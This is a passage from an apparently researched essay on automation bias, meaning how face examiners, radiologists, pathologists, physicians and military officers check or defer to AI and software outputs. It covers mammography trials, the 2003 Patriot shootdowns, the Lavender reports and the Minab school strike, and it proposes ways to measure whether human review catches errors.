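Most of these experiments used untrained lay people who had nothing at stake and could not make further enquiries. The lack of training is less of a limitation than it might seem, because many people who run face searches are untrained too. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 US government report that only 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training, and that untrained users at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches. The passport officers in White's experiment also did no better than the untrained participants.

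The results apply less well to specialist examiners, who are more accurate and more cautious about saying "same". But expertise may not stop them from being swayed. Dror's fingerprint examiners were professionals, and in a 2019 experiment that Stewart and Kukucka describe, misleading information influenced experienced crime scene investigators as much as students. Neither experiment used faces, so it is uncertain how much a computer's match would influence a trained face examiner.

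Stewart and Kukucka's experiment has further weaknesses. Only 21 of the 149 participants made fewer than two errors on a six-item attention check. The culprit was never among the candidates, so the experiment can't show whether scores help people find him when he is there. The innocent faces also weren't especially similar to the culprit, whereas a real search of millions of photos could return much closer lookalikes.

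The experiments also differ from real work in how often the computer's matches are right. White's lists included the applicant half the time, but by one estimate only about 1 passport application in 400 is fraudulent. People tend to overlook things they rarely encounter, so passport officers may miss even more frauds at work than they did in the test. Nobody knows how often police searches return the right person. A police officer who has seen many matches lead to convictions may come to expect the next one to be right, but these experiments could not measure that effect because they were short and gave no feedback on answers.

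## Radiologists who read scans with AI

Radiologists train for years to read images and do it all day, so they ought to be better at checking an AI identification than police officers who compare strangers' faces. Researchers can also often find out from a biopsy or a later scan whether the radiologist or the AI was right.

### When the software marks nothing

Long before current AI, radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram. US regulators approved it in 1998. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) tested how well people find cancers that the software has missed. Twenty professional film readers saw the software's output for 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer, and decided whether to recall each woman. The output was wrong for half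 of the cancers, an unusually large share that the researchers chose deliberately. Another 19 readers judged the same cases without the software.

The readers who had the software found fewer cancers, and the gap was widest for cancers the software had failed to mark. These look like omission errors. Different people read the scans with and without the software, so some of the gap may reflect differences in skill, but later experiments have found the same thing. According to *The message matters*, people miss fewer cancers when the software marks them correctly, but miss more than they would without it when it marks nothing or marks the wrong place.

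CAD also disappointed in ordinary practice. Fenton and colleagues reported in 2007 that after US screening centres introduced it, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Biopsies rose by about a fifth, with no clear increase in cancers found. Current AI is much more accurate than those programs, so their error rates no longer apply. The omission errors are still relevant, because they depend on how people respond to an unmarked image.

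### Wrong suggestions from a purported AI

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, found evidence of this bias in radiologists. The researchers had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system, but that the researchers had written themselves. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from no finding to a high suspicion of cancer. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

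Radiologists at every level did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives the average experience of each group:

| Group | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
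| Very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but still chose the wrong category more than half the time. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch called the effect on highly experienced radiologists surprising. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category, which in a clinic would mean needless tests.

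These figures probably overstate how much harm the wrong suggestions did. They compare radiologists' accuracy after wrong suggestions with their accuracy after right ones, which presumably helped, rather than with their accuracy unaided. If an inexperienced radiologist would have been correct 60% of the time unaided, the right suggestions raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points and the wrong ones lowered it by about 40. Some mistakes would also have mattered little to a patient. For example, choosing "benign finding" instead of "no finding" counts as an error on this measure, but neither category leads to a biopsy.

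The experiment also gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, because anyone who recognised that the first ten suggestions were right could reasonably expect the next ones to be right too. The system was then wrong in 30% of cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. But real AI may make mistakes that are harder to catch than invented ones, because it tends to go wrong on images that people also find difficult.

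### When radiologists give AI too little weight

A larger experiment found nearly the opposite problem. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays of past patients and estimate the probability of each of several conditions. Depending on the round, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with AI predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was a real system from 2019. Beforehand, the researchers explained how well it had done in tests and showed the radiologists 50 examples of its output.

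Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average, although seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists did take the AI into account, since the gap between their estimates and its predictions shrank by 18.3% when they could see the predictions.

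To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combine the two opinions:

log(odds with AI) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI prediction) + *d* × log(odds without AI)

The odds of disease are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent. If the AI's prediction and the radiologist's own reading were independent evidence, the correct weight for each would be 1. The radiologists gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and their own reading a weight of 0.88. An AI prediction strong enough to multiply the odds of disease by 8 would therefore multiply the radiologists' estimate of those odds by only 8^0.26, or about 1.7.

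This algorithm aversion can't be the whole explanation, because someone who adjusts an estimate too little in the right direction still ends up with a better one than before. Radiologists did worse with the AI's prediction than without it when the prediction was uncertain, with a probability in the middle of the range. They did better when it was a confident prediction that a condition was absent, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

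Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to radiologists treating the AI's prediction as a separate piece of evidence, even though it is based on the same X-ray they are looking at. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, and that for one patient a radiologist puts the chance at 50% and the AI at 30%. If the AI usually gives a higher number when the condition is present and the X-ray looks this suspicious to a radiologist, the 30% should lead the radiologist to lower the estimate. A radiologist who treats the prediction as separate evidence raises it instead, because 30% is three times the base rate.

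The researchers calculated that ignoring the overlap would push a radiologist in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. In those assessments, seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists less accurate, though it would have made them more accurate if they had combined the evidence correctly. A radiologist can therefore give AI too little weight overall and still make errors by following it. Fear of liability for a missed disease doesn't explain the pattern, because radiologists also lowered their estimates when the AI predicted with high confidence that nothing was wrong.

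Radiologists varied widely around the average, and 48% improved with AI. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed the data for 15 findings, counting any estimate above 50% as a "yes". Accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more from AI. That makes sense, because people who know how often they are wrong should be better at deciding when to defer to the AI. But this is a correlation, so it doesn't show that training people to judge their own accuracy would help.

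People's beliefs about the AI may explain part of the contrast with Dratsch's results. Participants in another experiment, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), also gave AI advice too little weight, but they seemed to give it more if they thought the AI was more accurate. Dratsch's radiologists had just seen the AI make ten correct suggestions in a row. They also received a single category that they could accept, whereas Agarwal's radiologists received a probability and had to decide how far to move towards it.

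### Pathologists and doctors with wrong advice

In a pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, AI made 28 experts' estimates of the share of tumour cells more accurate on average but made some of their decisions worse. The experiment used a real AI model that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Seeing the model's estimates reduced the experts' average error from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0.

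But the exact share often matters less than whether it is above 25%, the minimum for one common type of DNA test. In 67 of 560 assessments, experts switched from the side of that threshold they had chosen when working alone to the AI's side. They corrected a mistake 29 times and abandoned a right answer 38 times. The experiment's 7% rate is those 38 harmful switches divided by all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so the rate among wrong AI outputs must have been higher.

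Experts with more experience relied less on the AI, as in Dratsch's experiment. The experts also felt more confident with AI than without it, and they relied on it more when they felt confident. Their confidence was thus a poor sign that they had checked the output independently.

Doctors can also follow wrong advice from language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had 20 hours of training in using AI. For half of them, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, while the others scored 84.9%. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the doctors given wrong advice scored about 23 percentage points lower on those.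 The training evidently didn't protect them fully, though the experiment had no untrained group to show whether it helped.

### Real AI in working clinics

Unlike these recent experiments, the randomised MASAI trial in Sweden affected patients' care. Radiologists in the trial found more cancers with AI while doing less reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, gives the trial's final results, which cover the cancers that screening missed.

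An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled round, or within two years of a woman's last round. If low AI scores had led radiologists to overlook many visible cancers, more interval cancers should have appeared with AI. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 without it (1.76 per 1,000). The difference could be due to chance, since the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. That range narrowly excludes the 20% increase that the researchers had set in advance as unacceptable.

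AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. Radiologists in both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, so the extra detections did not come just from recalling more women. The trial is strong evidence that AI-supported screening worked as a whole, but weaker evidence about how well radiologists check the AI, because its results don't show how often a radiologist corrected a wrong score.

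*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on the German PRAIM study, which covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites from 2021 to 2023. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and the recall rate was slightly lower with AI. But the study was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI-supported software, and some used it mainly for examinations that the AI had already tagged as normal. The researchers adjusted for this, so the comparison depends on how well the adjustment worked.

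In PRAIM, the AI tagged more than half of all examinations as normal and raised an alert if a radiologist had judged a highly suspicious examination to be normal. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156, so they did not defer to the alerts automatically. The study could not yet show how many of those rejections spared women needless tests and how many left a cancer undetected.

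The "normal" tags allow a rough estimate of omission errors. In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 examinations as normal, and radiologists found 20 cancers among them, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the comparison group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 such examinations, or 2.3 per 10,000. At that rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers, 16 more than they did.

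Omission errors would produce that shortfall, and radiologists in the AI group read tagged examinations in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for examinations that had neither a tag nor an alert. But this doesn't prove that the tags caused omission errors, because the numbers are small and unadjusted, and the two groups of examinations may have differed. The tags also appeared in the worklist, so some radiologists in the comparison group may have seen them before switching to other software. Even if the tags caused all 16 misses, the alerts led to 204 diagnoses.

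### How screening can improve while AI errors get through

An invented example shows how radiologists can become worse at catching the software's misses while screening as a whole gets better. Suppose that 100 of the women screened have cancer, and that the software marks 90 of the cancers and misses ten:

| | Cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software marks the cancer | 90 | 68 | 77 |
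| Software misses the cancer | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | 80 |

The totals are close to MASAI's detection rates of 73.8% and 80.5%, but the split between marked and missed cancers is made up. In this example, radiologists find half as many of the cancers the software missed as they would have found alone. Patients are still better off, because the marks help radiologists find nine more of the cancers the software marked. A hospital that looked only at the total would not notice that its radiologists were catching fewer of the software's misses.

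Suppose a researcher tests the same radiologists on 100 cancers, of which the software misses 50, the same proportion as in Alberdi's experiment. If the radiologists detect marked and missed cancers at the same rates as before, they find about 68 without the software and 58 with it. Detection falls by 10 percentage points, even though the radiologists behave as they did in the clinic, where it rose by 6. Alberdi's and Dratsch's experiments included many wrong outputs because that is the only practical way to study how people respond to them, so their averages are weak evidence of whether AI helps patients.

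The clinical trials have the opposite limitation, because wrong outputs are so rare that good average results are weak evidence of how people respond to those errors. In the screening populations covered by *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence*, between 0.64% and 1.22% of women had cancer. If 0.6% of women have cancer and the software misses a tenth of those cancers, a radiologist who reads 5,000 examinations a year will encounter only about three such misses. The radiologist may never learn of a miss if the cancer is found only later.

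Like passport officers looking for rare frauds, radiologists may catch a smaller share of the AI's errors at work, where errors would be much rarer, than in a test.

### After years of use

Radiologists' willingness to overrule AI can change as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists at a large US academic health system that uses AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays an orange alert with a picture of the suspicious area.

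In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. When the AI reported no clot, they disagreed 2% to 3% of the time throughout. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the drop could mean either that radiologists had learned how good the software was or that they had begun to defer to it. The software's maker also improved the display of results during this period.

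The rejection rate alone doesn't show whether radiologists caught the AI's false alarms. If 12% of the clots the AI reported were false alarms, radiologists who rejected 12% of its reports might have caught all of them or none. Death rates among patients stayed roughly the same after radiologists began using the AI, which is evidence against a disaster, but death rates are too coarse a measure to reveal a modest number of wrong diagnoses.

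Radiologists still differed widely after five years. Some rejected half of the AI's positive results, while others accepted nearly all of them. Those who looked at the alerts moderately often, hovering the cursor over about a quarter of them, agreed with 91% of positive results. Those who looked rarely and those who looked most often each agreed with 81%. Similar rates of disagreement may therefore come from ignoring the software or from checking it closely. If a hospital relies on a radiologist's review, the kind of check it gets varies greatly with who is on duty.

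Long use of AI might also erode the skill doctors need to check its output. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations that doctors at four Polish centres did without AI before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

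If AI caused the drop, doctors became worse at unaided examinations within months of starting to use it. But the study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed over the same period. The doctors were also not radiologists, so the size of the effect may not carry over to reading scans. MASAI and PRAIM can't settle this, because neither study reports how well radiologists read without AI after getting used to it. PRAIM notes that its data come from an early learning phase and that the way radiologists work with AI may change.

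Loss of skill would matter most when the software suddenly became less reliable. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of Google's mammography AI in Britain's National Health Service. Counting cancers that were found only in later years, the AI detected 54.1% of cancers on 115,973 past mammograms, while the first human reader had detected 43.7%. But when 12 sites ran the AI on new cases, without letting it influence care, its scores had shifted so much that the researchers had to recalibrate its threshold.

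## Military officers who approve AI-proposed targets

An officer who approves a wrong target may never find out if nobody checks what the strike hit, whereas a radiologist who wrongly follows the software may learn of the mistake from a biopsy. Outsiders know about officers' decisions from a few official inquiries, from journalists with unnamed sources and from experiments. Inquiries can draw on recorded data and crew interviews, but they cover only the disasters. Unnamed sources can describe an ordinary day's work, but readers can't check what they say. Experiments can measure how people respond to wrong advice, but the participants know that no strike will follow.

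### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented cases of deference to a military system predate today's AI. The Patriot, a US Army air defence system, tracks objects by radar, classifies them by rules that programmers wrote, and can fire automatically or when its crew approves. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22–23. A British board of inquiry reconstructed what happened, and the Ministry of Defence published its findings in 2004. The system classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria were broad enough to cover many types of such missile from around the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them.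 They sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

The board found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had covered generic threats more than false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

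On April 2, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala after the system misidentified it as a ballistic missile. Between the two shootdowns, a US F-16 pilot had fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft. In a 2005 report on the system's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised the electronic challenge system, poor information sharing between units, and a largely automatic way of operating in which crews learned to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control.

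The review also described a severe base-rate problem. Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If, for illustration, the software mistook an aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real missiles, and only 9 in 13 warnings (69%) would be right. At one sortie in 1,000, there would be 41 false alarms and only 18% of warnings would be right.

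The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had reasons to trust the software, so it would be unfair to call them simply biased. The software identified the aircraft as an incoming missile, the only other available check supported that identification, and waiting might have killed them. They had little independent information and little time, and nobody had taught them what a false alarm looked like. Kahn and colleagues use the Patriot case as their example of how an organisation can build automation bias into its training and procedures.

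Their contrasting example is the US Navy's Aegis system, whose crews learned to rely more on human judgement. Human judgement can fail too. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that Aegis had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing, although crew members had reported that it was descending towards them.

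### Lavender

Nothing comparable to the Patriot inquiries exists for Israel's use of AI in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender as a program that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said that it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects, and that the military knew from a sample that about one in ten identifications was wrong.

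One officer quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine 'Lavender' To Target Hamas* spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and called the human role "a stamp of approval". According to the investigation, officers often checked only that the target was a man, because the armed groups have few or no women in their ranks.

Checking only that a target is male would catch few mistakes, because a program trained to find fighters would probably err mostly on men, such as a fighter's brother or someone who has been given a fighter's old phone. Suppose the program marks 1,000 people, of whom 900 are correctly marked men and 100 are errors. If ten of the errors are women, the check removes those ten, leaves the other 90 in place, and raises accuracy from 90% to just 91%. If half of the errors are women, the check removes 50 and accuracy rises to 95%.

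The Israeli military denied the account, saying that it did not use AI to identify terrorist operatives, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. In a Washington Post story carried by the NZ Herald, an intelligence official said an officer must sign off on every recommendation from such systems, and the military said its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. An article in *JUSTICE*, a legal journal, describes the principle that only a commander can make the final decision to use force, but it also lists automation bias among the technical challenges.

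Both sides agree that a person approved each target, but they disagree about what that person did before approving it. A rule requiring an officer's signature doesn't settle this, because the signature looks the same after 20 seconds as after two hours. The six officers may not have been typical, since people who talk to investigative reporters are often those troubled by the work. The military has an interest in describing its rules rather than its practice, and it has published no records that would let anyone compare the two.

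Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think early reports that officers approved targets in seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they attribute how Lavender was used to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders chose to accept. If they are right, commanders made the main decision before any officer looked at a name. Reminding an officer about automation bias would change little if that officer had been ordered to apply a loose standard.

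### The school in Minab

The US war with Iran began on February 28, 2026, with AI-supported targeting on a much larger scale. American forces used the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources in one program. Michael Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said Maven identified priority targets and helped choose the weapons. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month.

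A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but planning had gone on for weeks before the first strike, so that was not the time available to review each one. The staff may still have been small. Before the war, a 20-person Army unit using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people in Iraq, according to a study that Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite.

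The places hit on the first day included the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and other counts range from 156 to at least 175. According to Air Force Times, the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website.

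In September the UN mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the US had carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime (AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), the mission concluded that the US had aimed at the school building and rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base had gone astray. That fits a mistaken identification, in which the weapon hits the building it was aimed at but the building was wrongly listed as a target.

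Most of what is publicly known about the cause comes from unnamed officials. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably resulted from a common human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* similarly blames people working from outdated information, who would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old satellite pictures with new ones.

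Later reports suggest that the military had the correct information. A letter from 25 senators, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), summarises press accounts that an analyst had noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but in a tool that was not connected to the database planners drew targets from. In July, three sources told CNN that the targeting platform itself had carried repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials had ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

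The most direct allegation of deference came in October. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cites people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility and that Maven then recommended it as a target for the first day. They also said that some personnel at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site.

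These accounts don't necessarily conflict. People failed to update a record, Maven may have put the record on a list of recommendations, and staff may have assumed that anything on the list had been checked. But nobody has officially established this. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the inquiry's report in April. The Pentagon had not released any findings by November 26. AI's role in the strike is therefore suspected, and the public evidence for it is second-hand.

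If the reports are right, the building in Minab was where the database said it was, but its description was out of date, and Maven didn't misread an image. An officer who checked the recommendation against the same database would have found that it agreed, which is why rules on second sources for targets matter so much. If the warnings were on the screen, the software had flagged its own weak evidence, and ignoring them was a failure to heed it. Misreading images is a separate weakness, and Air Force Times cites older figures of about 60% accuracy for Maven and 84% for human analysts.

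US forces have also made such mistakes without any reported use of AI. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) describes a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. An Air Force inspector general's review of the 2021 strike found that confirmation bias had led analysts to interpret what they saw to fit their belief that they were following a bomber. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties have often come from "false assumptions that go unchallenged" and that AI that copies existing procedures can speed up such errors.

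### Friend or enemy aircraft

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the first large experiment on this question and published it in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. In 2022 they surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether aircraft belonged to their own side or to an adversary from the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds and then ten test rounds, in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds for each picture.

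In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether it came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was right, and whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested. People were more likely to change their answer when the adviser was well tested. Those with the least background in AI were slightly averse to the algorithm, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. The result for the most knowledgeable is based on few people, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

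In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer after AI advice | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Changed answer after human advice | 11.1% | 6.1% |
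| Changed answer, adviser well tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer, adviser still being tested | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Followed AI advice when it was wrong (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. They also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, while the young people in the public sample hardly did. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference in either group, and Howard and colleagues found the same with labels on pairs of faces.

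The paper's best-known figures, 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public, are lower because they are the share of all the easier AI rounds in which participants followed wrong advice, and those rounds include ones where the advice was right. The 8.3% and 18.2% figures are closer to *q*, the over-reliance rate, though they leave out any reliance on wrong advice that matched the participant's first answer.

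The paper also reports that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. But the 45% seems to include many people who answered correctly, received matching advice from the AI and kept their answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, about 524 rounds should have included AI advice, and the analysis covers 516. It should have covered about half as many if it were limited to rounds in which the AI disagreed with the cadet's first answer. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

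The researchers suggest that military education made the difference between the groups, though they say they can't prove it. Another possible explanation is that the public got only 52% right in practice, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets still did better after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. But they took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common, and they were volunteers from one country. They were also students earning a small amount of course credit, and none had yet commanded anyone in a war.

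### A replica system and 2,015 Israeli personnel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, comes closer to real targeting. They rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI decision-support system that a military uses, and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants judged proposed strikes based on intelligence from either the system or human analysts.

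Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from humans rather than AI, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. The gap between AI and human sources disappeared when participants received more detail about the basis for the recommendation. These explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluation, according to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*.

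This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically trust a computer more than a colleague, but we can learn less from it about how well they check targets. Suppose, hypothetically, that officers approve 70% of wrong targets when a human proposes them and 60% when an AI does. By this measure they are averse to the algorithm, yet they still approve most of the wrong targets it proposes. The published summaries compare only the two sources and don't report how often officers approved right and wrong targets.

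The same problem makes it hard to judge whether the explanations helped. They made officers as willing to approve AI-proposed strikes as human-proposed ones, which is an improvement if most of the additional strikes approved are on the right targets. But explanations may only lead people to demand less evidence, as in Benk and Miller's word puzzles. If a record is outdated, as it was in Minab, an explanation based on it could be detailed and persuasive even though the building had since become a school.

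### Weighing testimony against experiments

Abraham's sources describe officers who approved nearly every target, whereas officers in the Israeli experiments were wary of AI. Who took part and under what conditions may explain some of this difference. Participants in an experiment read a short scenario, know that researchers will see their answers, and are not trying to meet a quota or mourning colleagues. One of Abraham's sources said that everyone there had lost people on October 7 and that the machine "did it coldly", which made it easier. According to a reader's summary under Schneier's post, participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes in the experiments too. If so, approval rates could be much higher in a real war than on a questionnaire.

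The two bodies of evidence also concern different decisions. In the experiments, aversion was strongest when a strike would harm many civilians, and participants had to weigh that harm themselves. According to Abraham's sources, the military had decided in advance that killing up to 15 or 20 civilians was acceptable for each junior militant. The military denied this. An officer following such a rule would not face the question that made participants hesitate. The officer could distrust the software, prefer a human analyst's word, and still approve the name in 20 seconds because that was the job.

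The experiments therefore don't refute the testimony, and the testimony doesn't show that officers were in awe of the machine. The Patriot inquiries deserve the most weight, because investigators had the system's data and the crew's own accounts. They traced the crews' trust to their training and the way the Army operated the system. That is also the most plausible reading of the Lavender reports, if those are accurate. It would make the problem easier to fix than a deep-seated human bias, provided that commanders want to fix it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy, and a commander who wants speed has little reason to ask for a slower check. Workload and time pressure, which affect operators in every field, would also discourage slower checks.

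### The records that would settle it

Targeting software could log what it proposed, which evidence the officer opened, how long the review took and what the officer decided. Investigators could then match each decision with a later assessment of what the strike hit, and compare AI-proposed targets with those proposed by human analysts. Approval rates alone would not be enough, because officers with similar rates can differ widely in how many wrong targets they reject. Suppose that two officers each review 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are wrong, and each approves 95% of the right ones. If the first officer approves 45 of the wrong targets and the second approves 15, their overall approval rates are about 95% and 92%, but the first has stopped five wrong strikes and the second has stopped 35.

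Later assessments are often impossible or unreliable in wartime, so exercises may provide better evidence. An armed force could plant known errors, such as a former barracks that is now a clinic, among the proposals in a long exercise with a realistic workload. Officers would know that errors were possible, but not how many there were or where. Some would see the proposals labelled as AI output, and others the same proposals labelled as a colleague's work. Comparing the two groups would show how much the AI label affects their decisions, and the share of planted errors they approved would show whether their review catches mistakes.

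Much of the evidence on Minab is presumably already in the unpublished inquiry. It could show whether Maven ranked the school as a priority or merely displayed an entry that planners had already chosen, who saw the warnings about old intelligence, and whether anyone opened a recent satellite picture. The hardest question would be whether planners using the same database without Maven would have put the school on the first day's list. If so, the outdated record was the main cause. If they would have left it for a later day, someone might have had time to notice the wall.

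## Time, workload and blame

An operator who suspects that an AI identification is wrong may still accept it. The case for a human check depends on the operator having the time, the authority and a reason to refuse. The officer who described spending 20 seconds on each Lavender target had too little time for a real check. Other operators have enough time, but they stop noticing errors because errors are so rare, or they accept the identification because refusing takes more work and carries more personal risk.

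### Two seconds or ten

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), Hua, Hancock and Carragher showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces, a third for two seconds, a third for five and a third for ten. After each pair disappeared, participants said whether it showed the same person, saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system, and then gave a final answer. The system was right on 92.3% of pairs, and the researchers told participants this.

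| Time to look | Accuracy before seeing the system's answer (approximate) | Accuracy after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 63% | 77.6% |
| 5 seconds | 65% | 79.3% |
| 10 seconds | 68% | 79.8% |

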